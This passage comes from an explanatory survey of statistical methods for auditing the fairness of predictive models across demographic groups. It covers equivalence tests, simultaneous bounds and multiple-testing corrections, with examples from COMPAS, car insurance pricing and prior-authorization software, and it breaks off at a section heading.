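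A non-significant result doesn't show that there are no disparities, because the confidence region contains many other lists of disparities too. Suppose an audit covers ten groups of 100 people, the reference value is 80%, and every group scores exactly 80%. Each group's standard error is 4 points. Even with these equal scores, by the normal approximation, the region includes a list in which one group's true accuracy is 17 points below the others.

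The rule's conclusion also depends on the assumption that the test would probably have rejected a model with a serious disparity. This is an assumption about the test's power, and the rule includes no check of it. The rule therefore sets no limit on how often an unfair model passes, because the 5% level only limits how often a fair model fails.

Suppose the true accuracy is 70% in one of ten equally large groups and 80% in the other nine. With 100 people per group, a 5% joint test of equal accuracy detects the problem only about 30% of the time. The rule would therefore certify this model 70% of the time, and a smaller audit would certify it more often:

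| People per group | Chance of certifying the unequal model | Chance of certifying an equal model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 95% |
| 100 | 70% | 95% |
| 200 | 40% | 95% |
| 400 | 7% | 95% |

If a non-significant result earns a certificate, developers have an incentive to collect as little data as possible. In a very large audit, a developer would fail to get a certificate because of a half-point difference that is too small to matter.

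A non-significant result can also come from a mistake that inflates the standard error. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examined premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. To test for proxy discrimination, in which a rating factor stands in for race, they compared the factor's coefficient in two regressions, one with race and one without. The standard formula overstates the uncertainty in the difference between the coefficients because it treats the regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. With that formula, none of the 34 insurers showed a significant result, so an auditor who took non-significance as evidence of fairness would have certified them all. With the corrected formula, all 34 showed a significant result, and 16 also exceeded a threshold for practical importance. The data describe zip codes, not individual customers,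 so Huang and Hooker present these results as an illustration and not as a verdict on any insurer.

A power calculation is only a partial remedy, because an audit with adequate power can return a non-significant result and still not rule out the gap it was designed to detect. Suppose the auditor requires 80% power to detect a five-point gap, which takes a standard error of about 1.8 points. An observed gap of 3.4 points would not be significant, but its 95% interval would reach 6.9 points.

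### Reversing the null

Huang and Hooker conclude that significance testing "cannot provide positive evidence of fairness", and they recommend a method from drug regulation. The auditor chooses a tolerance Δ, which is the largest acceptable disparity, and takes as the null hypothesis that the disparity is unacceptable:

H₀: |e(G)| ≥ Δ  against  H₁: |e(G)| < Δ

If the null hypothesis is that the disparity exceeds the tolerance, rejecting it is evidence that the disparity lies within the tolerance. Failing to reject it leaves the model uncertified, so a small sample makes certification harder for the firm. Huang and Hooker see this as a way to move the burden of proof from the regulator to the firm.

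The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests, checks separately whether the data rule out a disparity of −Δ or lower and whether they rule out one of +Δ or higher. The auditor certifies the group if both tests reject at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% on its own side.

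The next table applies a five-point tolerance to four invented groups, with a known reference value of 80%.

| People | Accuracy | 90% interval for the disparity | p-value for zero disparity | Result at a five-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.0% | −6.6 to +6.6 | 1.00 | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 77.0% | −6.5 to +0.5 | 0.15 | Inconclusive |
| 1,600 | 77.5% | −4.2 to −0.8 | 0.02 | Within tolerance |
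| 400 | 71.0% | −12.7 to −5.3 | < 0.001 | Outside tolerance |

The group of 1,600 has a significant disparity but passes because the data show that the disparity is small, while the group of 100 can't pass even though it has no observed disparity. Huang and Hooker use the same three outcomes in their audit protocol and call them Pass, Fail and Insufficient Information.

Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, apply this logic to a product in use. Their company, Anterior, sells software that helps US health insurers decide whether to approve a treatment in advance. It either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. They took 7,166 cases that nurses had also reviewed, counted each disagreement with the nurse as an error, and compared error rates between groups with a tolerance of five percentage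 points. For most of the attributes they examined, the interval for the difference fell within the tolerance. For race and ethnicity the observed gap was small, but too few cases had a recorded race, so they reported the result as inconclusive, whereas the non-rejection rule would have counted it as a pass.

This is a company's audit of its own product, and the groups are broad: two sexes, two age bands, White and non-White, and two income levels inferred from insurance type. The intervals don't show how the product performs for older non-White women, for example. If the nurses were less accurate for some groups, agreement with them would not reveal it.

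### Why every group has to pass

Two one-sided tests are a case of multiple testing, but they need no correction. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives the example of a food safety laboratory that wants to show that a new potato variety contains about as much of some molecule as an existing one. The null hypothesis is that the difference is either too low or too high, and the laboratory has to reject both possibilities.

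The same argument extends to any number of groups. The null hypothesis is that at least one group is outside the tolerance, and we certify the model only if every group passes its own test. Suppose one group, say Hispanic women over 45, is outside the tolerance. A false certificate requires this group to pass along with all the others. It passes with probability at most 5%, so the probability that they all pass is also at most 5%, no matter how many other groups there are or how they overlap. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

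Adding groups to ordinary tests creates more chances to make a false claim, but here it creates more chances to withhold the claim, because every group must pass. This applies only to the single claim that all groups are within tolerance. If the auditor instead certifies each group that passes, false certificates accumulate as false alarms do in ordinary tests.

The cost is in power. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate for ten separate groups, the reference value is known, and the tolerance is five points. These are the chances that it passes:

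| People per group | Margin on each side | One group passes | All ten pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 points | 0% | 0% |
| 400 | 3.3 points | 61% | 0.7% |
| 800 | 2.3 points | 94% | 55% |
| 1,600 | 1.6 points | 99.9% | 99% |

With 400 people per group, a perfectly equal model passes less than 1% of the time, and it needs four times as much data to pass reliably. The smallest group determines the tightest tolerance an auditor can certify. A typical COMPAS intersection outside the Black and White categories has 44 people and a margin of nearly 12 points, so an auditor couldn't certify a tolerance below that, however good the group's results were.

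Some of this burden is avoidable, because the procedure is often far stricter than its 5% level suggests. If one of the ten groups of 400 were exactly five points below the reference and the others had no disparity, the model would pass only about once in 1,800 audits. Drug regulators face a version of this problem when they require a generic drug to match the brand-name drug on both total exposure and peak concentration. For such cases, Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*, adjust the significance level of the separate tests to allow for the dependence between outcomes. They show that their procedure is uniformly more powerful than the standard one.

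For the ten groups of 400, such an adjustment would raise the level of each test from 5% to about 17%. This brings the worst-case rate of false certificates up to 5%, and the equal model then passes 26% of the time, which is a large gain. An auditor may still dislike the adjustment, because a group five points below the reference now passes its own test 17% of the time. The overall rate stays at 5% only because the nine good groups often fail by chance.

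### Bounds for every group at once

A certificate for one tolerance is of little use to a reader who prefers another. Cherian and Candès instead calculate a bound on each group's disparity, such that all the bounds hold simultaneously with a chosen probability, say 95%. A reader can then apply any tolerance, or pick out the group that looks worst, without further correction.

The obvious way to build such bounds is to subtract the same margin, t, from every group's estimated disparity. The margin is the 95th percentile of the largest overestimate, ê(G) − e(G), across all groups, where ê(G) is a group's estimated disparity and e(G) is its true disparity. The resulting lower bounds all hold at once 95% of the time.

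Small groups make this method's bounds too loose for large groups. Suppose there are 19 separate groups of 25 people and one of 10,000, all with 80% accuracy. The small groups each have a standard error of 8 points, which accounts for nearly all of t's value of about 22 points. The large group's bound would also be 22 points below its estimate, although on its own it would need a margin of only 0.7 points. Very small groups cause a more serious problem: their estimates are so erratic that the largest error doesn't stabilize as the audit grows, and the bootstrap can't estimate its distribution.

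Cherian and Candès therefore multiply each group's error by roughly the square of its share of the cases, P(G), before taking the maximum. This shrinks the erratic errors enough for the bootstrap to work. The auditor resamples the whole dataset many times, records the largest weighted error each time, and takes the 95th percentile, t*. Undoing the weighting gives the bound

ê(G) − t* / P(G)²

This is valid but nearly useless for small groups. A group with 1% of the cases has a margin 2,500 times that of a group with half the cases, although its standard error is typically only seven times as large.

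The final version divides the weighted errors by a scaling factor s(G) before taking the maximum, and the bound becomes

ê(G) − t* × s(G) / P(G)²

When s(G) is proportional to P(G)^(3/2), the margin is proportional to 1/√P(G), like a standard error. This would bring back the original problem for the smallest groups, so Cherian and Candès stop reducing s(G) once a group's share falls below a threshold, such as 1%. Groups below the threshold still get valid bounds, but their margins widen quickly as the groups get smaller. At half the threshold, the margin is 2.8 times what it would be if it were still proportional to 1/√P(G). The scaling also makes the bounds for the very largest groups slightly looser.

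Cherian and Candès's main example is a model that predicts ranges, which should contain the true value 90% of the time (90% coverage). The input is a number between 0 and 5, and the groups are all the intervals whose endpoints are multiples of 0.1. There are 51 possible endpoints and so 51 × 50 / 2 = 1,275 intervals, most of them overlapping. From 4,000 cases, they conclude with 95% confidence that no interval of length 1 has coverage below 80.2%, and that none of length 2 has coverage below 83.0%. If the requirement were 80% coverage on every interval of length 1, we could certify the model from these data. If it were 85%, we could neither certify the model nor conclude that it violates the requirement.

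The guarantee holds only in large samples. In one set of simulations, bounds meant to hold simultaneously 90% of the time did so 84% of the time with 100 cases, 81% with 200 and 88% with 1,600. Cherian and Candès also offer a simpler yes-or-no certificate for each group at a fixed tolerance, which controls the probability of issuing any false certificate. In the hardest simulation, where every group was almost exactly at the tolerance, a procedure meant to limit that probability to 10% issued a false certificate in 17% of audits with 400 cases and 9.5% with 1,600. Each figure comes from 200 trials, so it could be off by several points. Still, the procedure clearly issued false certificates too often in small audits, where protection against them is most needed.

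Even a valid interval that includes zero supports a claim of equality only to the extent that it is narrow. It is easy to forget this and treat a non-significant difference as evidence of equality. Cherian and Candès, for example, write that their COMPAS intervals validate Northpointe's claim of equal predictive values for several Black subgroups.

### Tests that certify a violation

A tolerance can also go into the null hypothesis the other way round. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang and colleagues test

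H₀: 0 ≤ e(G) ≤ Δ  against  H₁: e(G) > Δ

where the auditor has chosen in advance which direction is harmful. Rejection now certifies a violation, and the burden of proof is on whoever alleges one. This suits a regulator who is considering a penalty. Failing to reject is no more a certificate of compliance than it was for the joint test.

This null covers a whole range of disparities, and the probability of a false alarm differs across it. It is highest when the true disparity is exactly Δ, so Tang and colleagues set the threshold for that case. Their statistic is zero if the estimated disparity is at or below Δ. Otherwise, it is the empirical likelihood statistic for the hypothesis that the disparity equals Δ. When the true disparity is exactly Δ, the estimate falls on either side about equally often. In large samples the statistic is therefore zero half the time and follows a chi-squared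 distribution with one degree of freedom the other half. They write this as

½χ²₀ + ½χ²₁

where χ²₀ stands for a quantity that is always zero. To get a 5% false alarm rate, the auditor needs the value that a χ²₁ variable exceeds 10% of the time, which is 2.71, or 1.645². The usual threshold of 3.84 would give only 2.5%. If the true disparity is below Δ, the false alarm rate falls towards zero as the sample grows.

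Suppose a group's error rate is 9 points above the reference, with a standard error of 2 points, and the tolerance is 5 points. The excess over the tolerance is 4 points, or 2 standard errors, so the statistic is about 4 (2 squared) and the p-value is half of 0.046, or 0.023. In large samples, this is an ordinary one-sided test.

Tang and colleagues worry that such a test misses too many violations near the tolerance, so they add two tests that are more sensitive, to give early warnings. Both split the group into random pairs of cases. A baseline component tests whether the differences within pairs average zero. A second component tests whether the sums within pairs are too large for the tolerance, but it counts only if the sums pass a preliminary check, the "gate", which they do 8% of the time when the disparity is exactly Δ. The auditor adds the two components and compares the total with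 3.84, the 5% threshold for the baseline component alone.

The total exceeds that threshold too often because the baseline component uses up the whole 5% before the gate opens. At the tolerance, the simpler screening test has a false alarm rate of about 9% by their formula. In the stronger version, an open gate practically guarantees rejection, so the rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 12.6%

Tang and colleagues acknowledge the excess and describe it as a trade-off for sensitivity. But the baseline component has a more basic weakness. Both members of a pair come from the same group, so the differences between them average zero regardless of the group's disparity. For a group well inside the tolerance, the 5% of alerts that this component produces are due to chance alone.

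The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of groups tested. Tang and colleagues simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 cases each and applied a standard false-discovery correction. When no group had any disparity, the two screening tests flagged at least one group in 23% and 30% of the audits, and the certification test flagged none. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the screening tests flagged at least one group in 27% and 90% of the audits, and the certification test did so in 5%. Running the certification test at a 10% or 15% level is a simpler way to get more warnings than using a screening test, and it raises the false alarm rate by a known amount and only near the tolerance.

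Tang and colleagues don't certify that the COMPAS gap in predictive values between Black and White defendants violates a three-point tolerance, but this doesn't show that the gap is under three points. With the corrected standard error found earlier, about 7.1 points is the smallest tolerance that these data could certify the gap as being within, so at three points the data support neither conclusion. Tang and colleagues list the version with the hypotheses swapped as an open problem for their screening approach. For formal certification, the two one-sided tests already cover it.

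### Relaxing the worst-group requirement

Any claim about the worst group becomes expensive as attributes multiply. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 full intersections, and each further attribute doubles the number. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, study how many cases an auditor needs to tell whether all groups equal the average or whether at least one differs from it by ε or more. They prove that with |G| equally common groups, any test on a random sample needs at least on the order of

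|G| / ε²

cases. The reason is that the disparity may affect only one group. Detecting a gap of ε there takes about 1/ε² of its members, and only one case in |G| comes from that group. For a gap of ten points and 50,000 cases, their bound shows that no test can cope with 18 yes-or-no attributes, even if the auditor accepts an error rate of 45%, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

They therefore replace the worst gap with an average over the worst groups. The measure comes from finance, where conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases. The auditor chooses a level α, and CVaR is the average gap among the groups with the largest gaps that together make up a share 1 − α of the total weight. With 1,000 equally weighted groups and α = 0.9, it is the average of the 100 largest gaps. At α = 0 it is the average gap over all groups, and at α = 0.999 it is the single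 largest gap.

The test doesn't estimate any group's result accurately. It estimates the variance of the true results across groups, the same quantity that Lum and colleagues tried to recover from noisy tables. The two are related by

variance across groups ≥ (1 − α) × CVaR²

so a CVaR of at least ε forces the variance to be at least (1 − α)ε². The test reports a disparity if the estimated variance exceeds half that amount. Two cases from a group are enough to contribute to the estimate, because the product of two independent results has the square of the group's true average as its own average. In a random sample, pairs from the same group start to appear once the number of cases reaches about √|G|. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that for fixed ε and α, the required sample does grow in proportion to √|G|, and that no test on a random sample of equally common groups can improve on this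 rate.

An auditor who controls the data collection can do better still by picking groups at random and taking two cases from each. The required number of cases is then on the order of

1 / (ε⁴(1 − α)²)

which doesn't depend on the number of groups, provided that each has a very small weight. In a simulation with 1,024 equally common groups, this method was almost perfect with only 100 cases. The simulated disparity was enormous, however: a fifth of the groups had a rate of 5% and the rest had 50%. For a five-point gap and α = 0.9, the formula gives 16 million before any constant factor. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that for small gaps, their random-sample test improves on worst-group testing only if ε is greater than |G|^(−1/3), again ignoring constants. At five points, that means more than 8,000 groups.

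The auditor gives up protection for isolated groups. If one group in 1,000 is 20 points below the rest, the worst gap is 20 points but CVaR at α = 0.9 is about 0.2. CVaR can never exceed the worst gap, so a large value proves that some group has a large disparity, but a small value proves little about any particular group. Unlike the non-rejection rule, this test limits both kinds of error if the sample is large enough, so a negative result is evidence that CVaR is below ε, but not that every group's gap is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the method could overlook rare groups that the sample misses, though they expect this to be uncommon. They advise auditors to choose the largest α that their amount of data allows. That is sensible for a screen, but it means that the number of groups the audit can overlook depends on how much data the auditor has.

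### Who sets the tolerance

All these methods require someone to decide how large a disparity is acceptable, which can't be determined from the data. Tang and colleagues leave that decision to the legal, ethical or practical context. Regulators have sometimes set a limit. For most generic drugs, the 90% interval for the ratio of average exposure to that of the brand-name drug must lie between 80% and 125%. US employment guidelines use a ratio of 0.8 between selection rates. Huang and Hooker take their tolerances from regulatory proposals for insurance, and note that Colorado and New York State now require firms to demonstrate that their pricing doesn't discriminate.

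When no regulator has set a margin, the firm often chooses its own. Selvaraj and colleagues justify their five points as the smallest difference that matters in the approval process. They fixed the margin before the analysis, so they could not commit the worst abuse and choose it to fit the results. But they also want the product to pass. A stronger justification would start from the harm. A five-point gap in error rates means 500 extra errors for every 10,000 people in the group, and the justification could then consider how much each error harms the patient and whether those affected would accept the gap.

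A tolerance of five percentage points allows larger relative disparities when errors are rare. If a model is wrong about 20% of people overall, a group with a 25% error rate passes, and its rate is a quarter above the average. If the model is wrong about 2% overall, a group with a 6.9% error rate also passes, at more than three times the average. A tolerance set as a ratio avoids this, but when outcomes are rare, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can produce a ratio of 0.8. Whoever sets the tolerance therefore has to choose between a difference and a ratio, as well as choosing the number.

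An auditor with no authority to set a tolerance can still report the smallest tolerance at which the data would be enough to certify the model. For each group, this is the size of the estimated disparity plus 1.645 standard errors, and for the whole model it is the largest of these figures. In the New York example, with White men as the reference, the figure for the group of 17 women is above 30 points, so the figure for the whole model is too.

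## Finding which groups differ

When a joint test rejects the null of no disparity, the auditor learns that at least one group differs from its reference value, but not which. Since some disparity almost always exists across many groups, Cherian and Candès consider it more important to locate the severe disparities than to test whether any exist.

In a small audit, though, the joint test still guards against mistaking noise for a pattern, as it did for the two flagged groups in the New York example. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) defends existence tests on practical grounds. Methods that identify the affected groups with statistical guarantees typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of cases. An existence test can work with a few thousand, and its yes-or-no answer helps decide whether the larger study is worthwhile.

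Even after a joint test rejects, testing each group separately at the usual level can produce too many false flags. Suppose one group out of 20 has a disparity so large that the joint test is certain to reject, and the other 19 have none. If the auditor then tests each group at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false flag among the 19 is 62%.

### Closed testing

Closed testing uses joint tests to determine which individual groups differ. The auditor may report that a group differs only if a test rejects the null for every set of groups that includes it. With three groups A, B and C, reporting that A differs requires rejecting the null for four sets: all three groups, A and B, A and C, and A alone.

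The COMPAS accuracies, compared with the illustrative 65% standard, give these seven tests. Each statistic is the sum of the groups' squared test statistics.

| Groups in the null | Statistic | 5% threshold | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, White and all others | 8.6 | 7.8 | 0.036 |
| Black and White | 6.6 | 6.0 | 0.037 |
| White and all others | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.042 |
| Black and all others | 4.2 | 6.0 | 0.13 |
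| White | 4.4 | 3.8 | 0.036 |
| Black | 2.2 | 3.8 | 0.14 |
| All others | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.16 |

White defendants appear in four of the null hypotheses, and the tests reject all four. The auditor can therefore report that accuracy for White defendants, at 67.0%, differs from the standard, but can't report a difference for either of the other groups. A Bonferroni correction would not identify any group, because multiplying the p-value for White defendants by three gives 0.11. Closed testing identifies one here because the modest deviations of the other two groups count as evidence in the joint tests.

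To see why this limits false claims, suppose B and C have no disparity. The auditor can name either one only after rejecting the joint null for B and C, which is true, and a 5% test rejects a true null at most 5% of the time. The same argument works for any number of groups, because the auditor always has to test the set of all groups without a disparity. The family-wise error rate is therefore at most 5%, as long as each joint test has a false positive rate of at most 5%.

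A joint test can show that disparities exist even when the data are too weak to identify any group that differs. In the earlier audit of ten groups that were each 1.5 standard errors from a fixed 80%, the joint test rejects (p = 0.013), but each group's own test gives p = 0.13, so closed testing can't identify any of them as different.

The number of joint tests roughly doubles with each extra group, from seven for three groups to 1,023 for ten and about 10²⁵ for 83. The auditor needs far fewer tests when the groups are disjoint and the reference value is fixed. In that case, among all sets of a given size that contain group A, the hardest to reject is the one that combines A with the groups closest to the reference value. The auditor only has to test that set for each size, which takes at most 83 tests per group.

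### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

If the auditor uses the Bonferroni test for every joint null, closed testing reduces to a procedure that Sture Holm published in 1979. The auditor sorts the K p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/K, the next with 5%/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its cut-off. Holm's method flags every group that a plain Bonferroni correction would flag, and sometimes more. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the groups overlap.

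Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a looser procedure in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. (The share counts as zero when the auditor flags no groups.) For a target rate q, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the i-th with i × q/K, finds the last one at or below its cut-off, and flags that group and all those before it. The next table applies both procedures to ten invented p-values, with 5% as the target.

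| Rank | p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.039 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Six groups have p-values below 5%. Plain Bonferroni flags two of them, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five. The fourth-smallest p-value is above its Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off, but the auditor still flags that group because the fifth-smallest meets its own cut-off.

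Benjamini–Hochberg flags more groups than Holm's method but gives a weaker guarantee. With Holm's method, at most 5% of audits will contain any false flags. Benjamini–Hochberg instead limits the share of flags that are false to an average of 5%, so a long list can contain many false flags. That average is over repeated audits, and the share in any one audit can be much higher.

Adding groups with very small p-values can also make Benjamini–Hochberg, unlike Holm's method, flag more of the original groups. Suppose the auditor adds ten groups with p-values near zero, perhaps by splitting one badly treated group into overlapping subgroups. The group with p = 0.039 is now 16th out of 20, so its cut-off rises to 0.040 and the auditor flags it, although nothing about that group has changed. Holm's method still flags only three of the original ten.

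In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang and colleagues use a joint test to judge the model as a whole and Benjamini–Hochberg to flag groups. The two can give different results. When ten groups are each 1.5 standard errors from the standard, the joint test rejects but Benjamini–Hochberg flags none of them. In the earlier audit where one group had 73% accuracy and nine had 80%, the joint test doesn't reject (p = 0.29), but Benjamini–Hochberg flags the low group because its p-value of 0.001 is well under the first cut-off of 0.005.

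### Flagging groups in COMPAS

Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS for groups whose false positive rate was more than five points above the average. They used data on 6,781 defendants, formed groups from race, sex and age, and set the false discovery rate at 10%. Their paper gives the number of groups as 58 in the introduction and 48 in the results.

Each group's standard error is estimated from the median distance that its estimated disparity moves across bootstrap resamples. The median is less sensitive than the standard deviation to the few extreme estimates that resampling small groups produces. A one-sided test of whether the disparity exceeds five points then gives the p-value.

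In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate is 45% for Black defendants and 32% overall, a gap that was already well known. The audit shows that the excess among Black defendants is concentrated in the younger ones. It also flags nearly every group of people under 25, whatever their race, which suggests that the score treats youth itself as a strong sign of risk. That finding would be more useful to a court than a joint p-value.

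The same procedure flagged three groups whose positive predictive value was at least five points below average: women, women under 25, and White women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three findings are not independent.

To check the error rate, Cherian and Candès drew repeated samples from Californian census data, where they could calculate every group's true disparity. With a 10% target, the actual false discovery rate was 4.5% or less in every setting they report. This is reassuring, but it wasn't a hard test, because few groups were close to the tolerance and a group well inside it rarely gets a small p-value.

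### Groups exactly at the tolerance

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (October 2026) addresses the harder case using the simulated audits of 26 groups mentioned earlier. Tang and colleagues divided 1,000 cases among disjoint groups and applied Benjamini–Hochberg with a 5% target to their certification test and their two screening tests. The metric had a standard deviation of 1, the reference value was known, and the tolerance was 0.25.

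When no group exceeds the tolerance, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of flagging any group. The first row of this table repeats that chance for groups exactly at the tolerance. The other rows give the average share of groups that each test flags when all groups exceed the tolerance. The data are normally distributed.

| True disparity in every group | Certification test | Simpler screening test | Stronger screening test |
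|---|---|---|---|
| At the tolerance (audits with a false flag) | 5% | 27% | 90% |
| 0.05 above (groups flagged) | 1% | 3% | 16% |
| 0.25 above | 29% | 32% | 59% |
| 0.60 above | 98% | 96% | 98% |

The simpler screening test is a poor tradeoff because it makes false flags five times as often as the certification test but detects hardly any more violations. The stronger screening test detects many more, but a larger share of its flags are false. When half the groups were at the tolerance and half were 0.25 above it, the stronger test found 58% of the violations and on average 16% of its flags were false, compared with 19% and 4% for the certification test.

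As with a single group, an ordinary test with a looser threshold works about as well. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg with a 30% target to one-sided tests would give a false discovery rate of about 15% in this setting, because only half the groups are at the tolerance. By a large-sample calculation, it would find about 60% of the violations.

Each setting had only 100 simulated audits, so the 5% figure has a standard error of about two points. With skewed data, the certification test again falsely flagged groups in 5% of audits, while the two screening tests did so in 37% and 85%. An ordinary t-test made no false flags on the skewed data, but it missed many violations. When every group was 0.10 above the tolerance, the t-test flagged 28% of the groups and the certification test flagged 60%.

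### Overlapping groups

Tang and colleagues prove that their certification test, combined with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the groups are disjoint and the reference value is known. Under these conditions the groups share no people or estimates, so their p-values are independent, as the original proof of the procedure requires.

Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the procedure also works under a form of positive dependence, in which groups tend to look bad together. Cherian and Candès show that overlapping groups have this property if the metric takes only the values 0 and 1 and the reference value is known. The reason lies in the people whom two groups share. Let m be the true average among them, and μ₁ and μ₂ the averages of the two groups. The covariance of the groups' estimates has the same sign as

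m(1 − m) + (m − μ₁)(m − μ₂)

All three averages lie between 0 and 1, so the second term is at least −m(1 − m), and the sum is never negative.

Other metrics lack this protection. Suppose prediction errors average $5 in one group and $15 in another, and are exactly $10 for everyone who belongs to both. A sample with unusually many shared members raises the first group's average and lowers the second's, so the two estimates are negatively correlated.

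An estimated reference value can have a similar effect. If the reference is the overall average, an unlucky sample in one large group lowers that average and makes the other groups look better by comparison. With a separate reference group, false flags cluster because the error in that group's estimate affects every disparity.

For arbitrary dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved only that the false discovery rate stays below the target multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For 58 groups, that factor is 4.6, so a 10% target guarantees only that the rate stays below 46%. The auditor can restore the 10% guarantee by dividing the target by 4.6, but this greatly reduces power. Based on earlier experiments and their own, Cherian and Candès expect the ordinary procedure to keep the rate within the target anyway. Their COMPAS audit relies on this expectation because it estimates the average false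 positive rate from the same data.

### Groups found by searching

Everything so far assumes that the auditor lists the groups before seeing the results. Many audits instead search for the groups with the worst results. Suppose the auditor has 50 yes-or-no facts about each person, none of them related to the model's errors. Pairs of these facts define 4,900 groups. The worst group will usually have a p-value below 0.001, and an auditor who reports only that group hides the other 4,899 tests. A valid correction has to cover every group that the search could have returned.

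Splitting the data is a simpler solution. Cherian and Candès suggest fitting a regression tree to one part of the data, treating each branch as a group, and running the flagging procedure on the other part. Ordinary p-values are valid on the second part because it wasn't used to choose the groups. The branches are also disjoint, which suits the theorem. However, splitting reduces power. If a test on all the data would detect a disparity 80% of the time, the same test on half the data would detect it about 51% of the time, even if the search finds the right group.

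Feng and colleagues split the data to jointly test calibration, which here means that the predicted risk is within a chosen tolerance of the true risk for everyone. On one part, they train several models to predict where the risk score is wrong. On the other, they sort people by the size of the predicted error, multiply each predicted error by the observed one, and keep a running total of the products from the top of the list. The test statistic is the highest total that any model reaches. If the errors are confined to a small group near the top, the total peaks there before other people's results dilute it.

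The threshold comes from simulating outcomes in which each person's true risk is at the edge of the tolerance. With a single split of the data, this keeps the false positive rate at or below the nominal level at any sample size. A cross-validated version uses the data more efficiently, but its guarantee holds only in large samples.

In an audit of a model that predicts whether patients at a San Francisco hospital will die within a year, the cross-validated test detected underestimated risks in every repetition at the largest sample sizes, more than five times as often as other methods. Follow-up plots suggested that the problem affected patients under 60 with predicted risks above 40%. The test's guarantee covers only whether a problem exists, so the auditor would need new data to confirm which patients it affects.

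### Trees with built-in tests

A tree can also use all the data to search for groups if it corrects for multiple testing at every step. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) tests whether the model's errors vary with each attribute, applies a Bonferroni correction across the attributes, and splits the data on the most significant one. It then repeats this within each part until no attribute is significant.

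For an attribute such as age, one version of FairTree sorts the n cases by age and adds up their prediction errors, Rᵢ, after subtracting the average error R̄. Its statistic is

S = max |Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)| / (σ̂√n)

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the errors and the maximum is over all ages at which the sum could stop. If errors are unrelated to age, the sum wanders around zero, and S exceeds 1.358 about 5% of the time in large samples. This fluctuation test therefore covers every possible age cut-off at once. The other version of FairTree uses a permutation test on the loss, here the squared error.

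Debelak compared both with SliceLine, which searches for groups with high average loss. One of its settings controls how large the excess must be. Each simulated dataset had five yes-or-no attributes, at most one of which affected the errors. At the default setting of 0.60, SliceLine never detected anything. The next table uses 0.90, which Debelak chose to make SliceLine as sensitive as possible. Each cell gives the false alarm rate when no attribute matters, followed by the detection rate when one attribute shifts the errors by 0.2 (0.4 standard deviations).

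| Cases | Permutation test | Fluctuation test | SliceLine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4%, 6% | 2%, 11% | 94%, 95% |
| 200 | 5%, 6% | 3%, 43% | 76%, 78% |
| 500 | 4%, 9% | 3%, 94% | 26%, 34% |
| 1,000 | 3%, 17% | 5%, 100% | 3%, 14% |

SliceLine's detection rate falls as the data grow because most of its detections in small samples are false alarms. Chance produces larger excesses in smaller groups, and a fixed setting can't adjust for this.

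The fluctuation test outperforms the permutation test partly because it measures whether predictions are too high or too low, and the simulated disparity is a shift of this kind. The permutation test and SliceLine use squared errors, which the shift raises only from about 0.25 to 0.29.

A valid test can still identify the wrong attribute. In another simulation, a grading model penalised essays on one topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The fluctuation test always detected a problem but identified the right attribute only 66% of the time.

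*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes a similar "unfairness tree" for medical risk scores. For each attribute, the tree compares how observed outcomes and predicted risks are distributed across that attribute's values. It computes p-values by shuffling each patient's outcome and prediction together among the patients. In 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients with no miscalibration, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time. Under the strongest miscalibration simulated, it made at least one split 94% of the time.

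Neher and Wolfson point out that the error control applies to each branching point separately. If only the first split is real, the tree runs two more tests, and the chance of a false split is about 10%. With 15 real splits, it runs 16 further tests and the chance rises to 56%. The estimated disparities in the final groups are also exploratory, because the algorithm picked the split points that made the groups look most different.

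They address this with held-out data. Using records of 30,510 heart-attack patients, they fitted six mortality models on 20% of the data, grew the trees on 60%, and re-estimated each group's disparity on the remaining 20%. The two sets of estimates correlated strongly, especially among groups of at least 50 patients. This shows that the general pattern is real, but it doesn't provide a confidence interval for any one group.

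### Two audits from late 2026

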